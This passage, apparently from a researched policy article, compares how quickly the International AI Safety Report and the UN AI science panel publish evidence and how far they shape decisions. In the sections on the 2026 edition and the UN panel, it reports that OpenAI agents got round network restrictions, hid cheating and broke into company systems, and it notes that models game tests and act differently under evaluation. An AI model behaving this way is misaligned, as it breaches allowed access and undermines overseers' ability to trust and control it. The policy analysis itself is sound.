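| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | About 40% | Over 60% |
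| Length of task, in human working time, that the best model completes half the time | About 40 minutes | Over two hours |

The article and the update used different starting points. The article measured the rise on Humanity's Last Exam from the beginning of 2025, while the update compared 26% in August 2025 with less than 5% for models released in early 2024, which makes the rise look about half as fast in the update. The starting points for task length also differ, with the update giving 18 minutes a year earlier. But if "over two hours" means the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5, both starting points imply that the length doubled about every four months.

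The update was slightly out of date when it was published. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the best score on SWE-bench Verified had passed 70% since the team finalised the text. OpenAI had already reported a score that high for GPT-5 in August.

The second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report, released on 25 November 2025, covered how developers manage risks and what technical safeguards they use (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The next full edition followed ten weeks later.

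Without the October update, the January edition's evidence on AI's capabilities would have been about 240 days old on average until the next edition (a lag of 55 days, plus half of the 370 days between editions). If the update's evidence ran to the end of August, the date of its latest test scores, the update reduced that average to about 160 days. The reduction would have been somewhat larger if the update had come in the middle of the year. Instead, readers had only the January text for eight and a half months and then received three publications in less than four months.

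The gain also applied only to the subjects in the update, so readers interested in privacy or copyright still had to rely on the January edition.

### The February 2026 edition

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used evidence published before December 2025, so the lag between the evidence cutoff and publication was about 65 days.

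The new edition of the Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. It no longer covered bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, partly so that it would complement the UN panel. It also included forecasts and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

The United States had left the advisory panel by 2026. The 2025 list includes an official from the US Department of Commerce, and the other countries on the list are the same in both years. Many of the writers and advisers still came from American universities and research groups, so the departure probably did little harm to the evidence, but the government with the most influence over leading developers no longer had a nominee.

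By December 2026 the evidence in the second edition was a year old. Three of its statements have fared differently:

The edition reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later that month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours. If "reliably" means four times out of five, the comparable figure from METR's curve is about 3.6 hours, with a lower bound of 1.5 hours. On that reading, the half-hour figure was too low by a factor of at least three within three weeks.

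The International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents in cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. People stopped them, so the incidents did not meet the report's definition or contradict its judgement. A minister who had taken that judgement as reassurance about 2026 would still have been badly surprised. The same paragraph of the report did warn that models were increasingly finding loopholes in tests.

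The edition said that AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's November estimate that progress had doubled in speed fits the last possibility. The edition's statement remains true, but a reader in December needs to know which possibility the evidence now favours.

New editions can also drop qualifications. The first Key Update reported that an AI system had found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws that organisers had planted for a hacking competition. The summary of the February edition reports 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which a reader could easily take to mean flaws that nobody had planted.

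No Key Update appears to have followed the second edition. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025), a page that officials revised in June 2026, lists only the two from 2025. The first update was ready eight and a half months after the first edition. On the same schedule, an update to the second edition would have been due around mid-October 2026, in time to cover the summer's break-ins, which the UN panel covered instead.

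### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel held its first meeting on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, ten months after the resolution. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

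The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes how the panel works. Its members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. UN officials provide the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work. The UN does not review or approve the findings, so governments have no control over them beyond choosing the panel's members.

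The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the environment, so it is much broader than the Safety Report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report came out days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting in Geneva that it was meant to inform. Business Standard reported the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would increase threefold to eightfold between one yearly report and the next.

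The panel published this report while OpenAI's agents were misbehaving. Outsiders could not have known how far this had gone, because the evidence was in company logs. The report warned about increasingly autonomous and deceptive systems, but the best example so far appeared only in a later publication.

The panel could provide one quickly because its mandate also allows thematic briefs on emerging issues. It released its first, about the break-ins, on 21 September 2026. The brief relies on disclosures by both companies, METR's August investigation and wider research. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system outside the laboratory: a goal that conflicted with human intentions, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control and noted that stopping these agents did not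 show that people could control more capable ones.

The brief's format also suits a fast-moving field. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI labels *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* an advance unedited version, and promises to post updated versions at the same address and keep the old ones available. Readers can then compare the dated first version with later ones, which avoids much of the confusion that zombie reviews caused in medicine, provided somebody updates the brief.

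A second brief, on how countries can build their ability to use AI, was out by 20 November, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network, UNIN. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing leading models. It also found that AI performs much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can sometimes get round safety protections more easily in them. These findings should go out of date slowly, and they probably matter more to most UN members than a break-in at an American company does.

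### Comparing the lags

| Publication | Latest evidence | Published | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, first edition | 5 December 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 55 days |
| Safety Report, second edition | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 65 days |
| UN preliminary report | Probably after the first meeting, on 3 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Probably under 120 days |
| UN brief on the break-ins | METR's investigation, August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | Three to seven weeks |

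The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), probably in May. That would be ten months after the preliminary report. With a 120-day lag, the evidence would be about nine months old on average over that period. The Safety Report's evidence would be about eight months old on average if the next edition arrives in February 2027. Both averages are close to the AI Index's and far lower than the IPCC's.

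In practice, the two bodies differed in 2026 in how they used briefs. The Safety Report team had invented the short update, but the UN panel used the format when the most important event of the year happened. Bengio leads both, and the Safety Report team may sensibly have left the subject to the panel because its time was limited. If so, governments are getting less independent confirmation than two separate assessments would suggest.

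### Objections to the panel

The United States objects to the UN's role. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such rules at the time. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, which shows that it objects to the panel itself, perhaps because shared findings make it easier to argue for shared rules. The panel cannot make rules, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy, so a government can reject a treaty and still use the panel's evidence.

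The panel's defenders see its link to governments as a strength. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article by Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies need both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and lose authority when they fail to balance the two. The panel has an advantage over the Safety Report in legitimacy, because nearly every country that voted supported its membership. But US opposition matters more than a single vote out of 119, since American companies develop most of the leading models and hold much of the evidence.

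Other critics accept the panel but dispute its science. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the preliminary report's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU AI Act. Salvaggio thinks the panel's wording puts more distance between AI systems and the people who design and train them. The report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so on this view its definition undermines its findings. Definitions deserve this attention because other bodies copy them, as EU lawmakers did with the 2011 definition of nanomaterials, and the copies can outlast the original.

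Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a related complaint about the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what their training and surroundings encouraged. In their account, developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. Describing the agents as "willingly" taking risks or making a "sacrifice", they say, shifts blame from the company to the software. They prefer ordinary corporate liability to technical remedies for a contested danger. They also object to the panel's choice of case and its lack of openness.

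The panel had anticipated part of this. The brief notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. It also points out that courts deciding civil liability would have to determine what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care and what to do about losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief does not keep to its own disclaimer, and the phrases they quote support them.

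The critics' objections to the content of the brief are weaker. Training that makes harmful shortcuts the logical route is close to what the panel means by misalignment, so the critics and the panel largely agree on what happened and disagree about who should fix it. To hold a company responsible, a court would also need a technical explanation of the failure, and the brief is one of the few public documents that provides one.

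### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies describe the same problem, which Bengio called the "evidence dilemma" in the first edition of the Safety Report. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave society unprepared or make prevention impossible. The second edition added that early measures that don't work can become entrenched. According to Xinhua, the UN panel warned that clear evidence may come too late to use.

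This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried that waiting would let a technology become entrenched, which usually takes years. Bengio worries that a dangerous ability may arrive, and somebody may misuse it, before researchers have studied it at all. In that case it doesn't help much that the technology is still easy to change.

Faster reports shorten only part of the delay before a government can act on good evidence, because researchers must first collect the evidence and officials must later write a rule. In Gabashvili's sample, the newest AI model in a study was already ten months old when a journal received the manuscript. The Safety Report's evidence is about eight months old on average. The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a quick piece of legislation, took about eight months. These delays add up to roughly 26 months, and a report with no delay would reduce the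 total to 18.

Faster publication also helps more with some kinds of evidence than others. Testers can measure a new model's abilities within weeks, and the first Key Update reported many such results. Effects on people take longer to measure, and publishing more often does not make the evidence for them firmer. In February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out, the Safety Report could report only that there was no sign of an effect on total employment and some evidence of falling demand for early-career workers in a few occupations.

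Even the evidence about abilities is becoming less dependable. The second edition describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what harm it will do after release. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently when tested. Publishing the report faster would not make these results more accurate.

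The first edition of the International AI Safety Report also mentioned deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action. Some company frameworks require particular safeguards when tests reach a threshold, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could neither establish nor rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons-related abilities, so it applied the stricter protections. The evidence was limited, but being wrong would have done little harm because a company can relax safeguards later.

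A trigger of this kind settles in advance who bears the uncertainty, much as the US Surgeon General's advisory on social media put the burden of proof on the platforms. The dilemma remains, because someone still has to choose the threshold early, with limited knowledge. Companies mostly choose their own thresholds. The second edition reports that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, nearly all voluntarily. A government could write similar triggers into law, and would then need current measurements far more than a comprehensive yearly report.

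### Has either body changed a decision?

Politicians have read and discussed the Safety Report. Its editions came out shortly before international summits in Paris and India, where governments presented them. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session at the Indian summit on 20 February 2026, in which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of the UK AI Security Institute discussed the second edition with Bengio. This shows that officials know of the report, but not that it changed what they did.

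The Safety Report's most plausible influence was through the people who worked on it. Bengio, the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake and the Spanish computer scientist Nuria Oliver all worked on the January 2025 edition, and all three chaired working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They presumably used what they had learned. But the EU had chosen them for their own expertise, and the code might have looked much the same without the Safety Report.

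Two days after the UN panel published its first brief, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reported that twenty countries and the EU had asked for a UN watchdog with the power to verify that developers comply with rules. This request is the strongest candidate for an effect of the brief, but twenty governments can hardly have negotiated it in a day or two. The break-ins, which had been public knowledge for weeks, are a likelier cause. The brief may have given supporters of the proposal something to cite, but the United States and China had not joined them.

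No one appears to have documented a dated government decision that resulted from either body's findings. Both are young, and the UN panel had been publishing for only five months by December 2026, so it would be unfair to expect much. Their design also makes influence hard to detect. The clearest sign would be a government adopting an option that one of them had proposed, but the Safety Report proposes none. The UN panel's September brief comes closer, since it reviews safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible models, but those practices were familiar long before the panel existed.

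The two bodies also lack a regular audience that has decisions to make. TEAP's reports go to governments that meet every year to vote on limits and funding. The UN panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views but cannot set binding limits.
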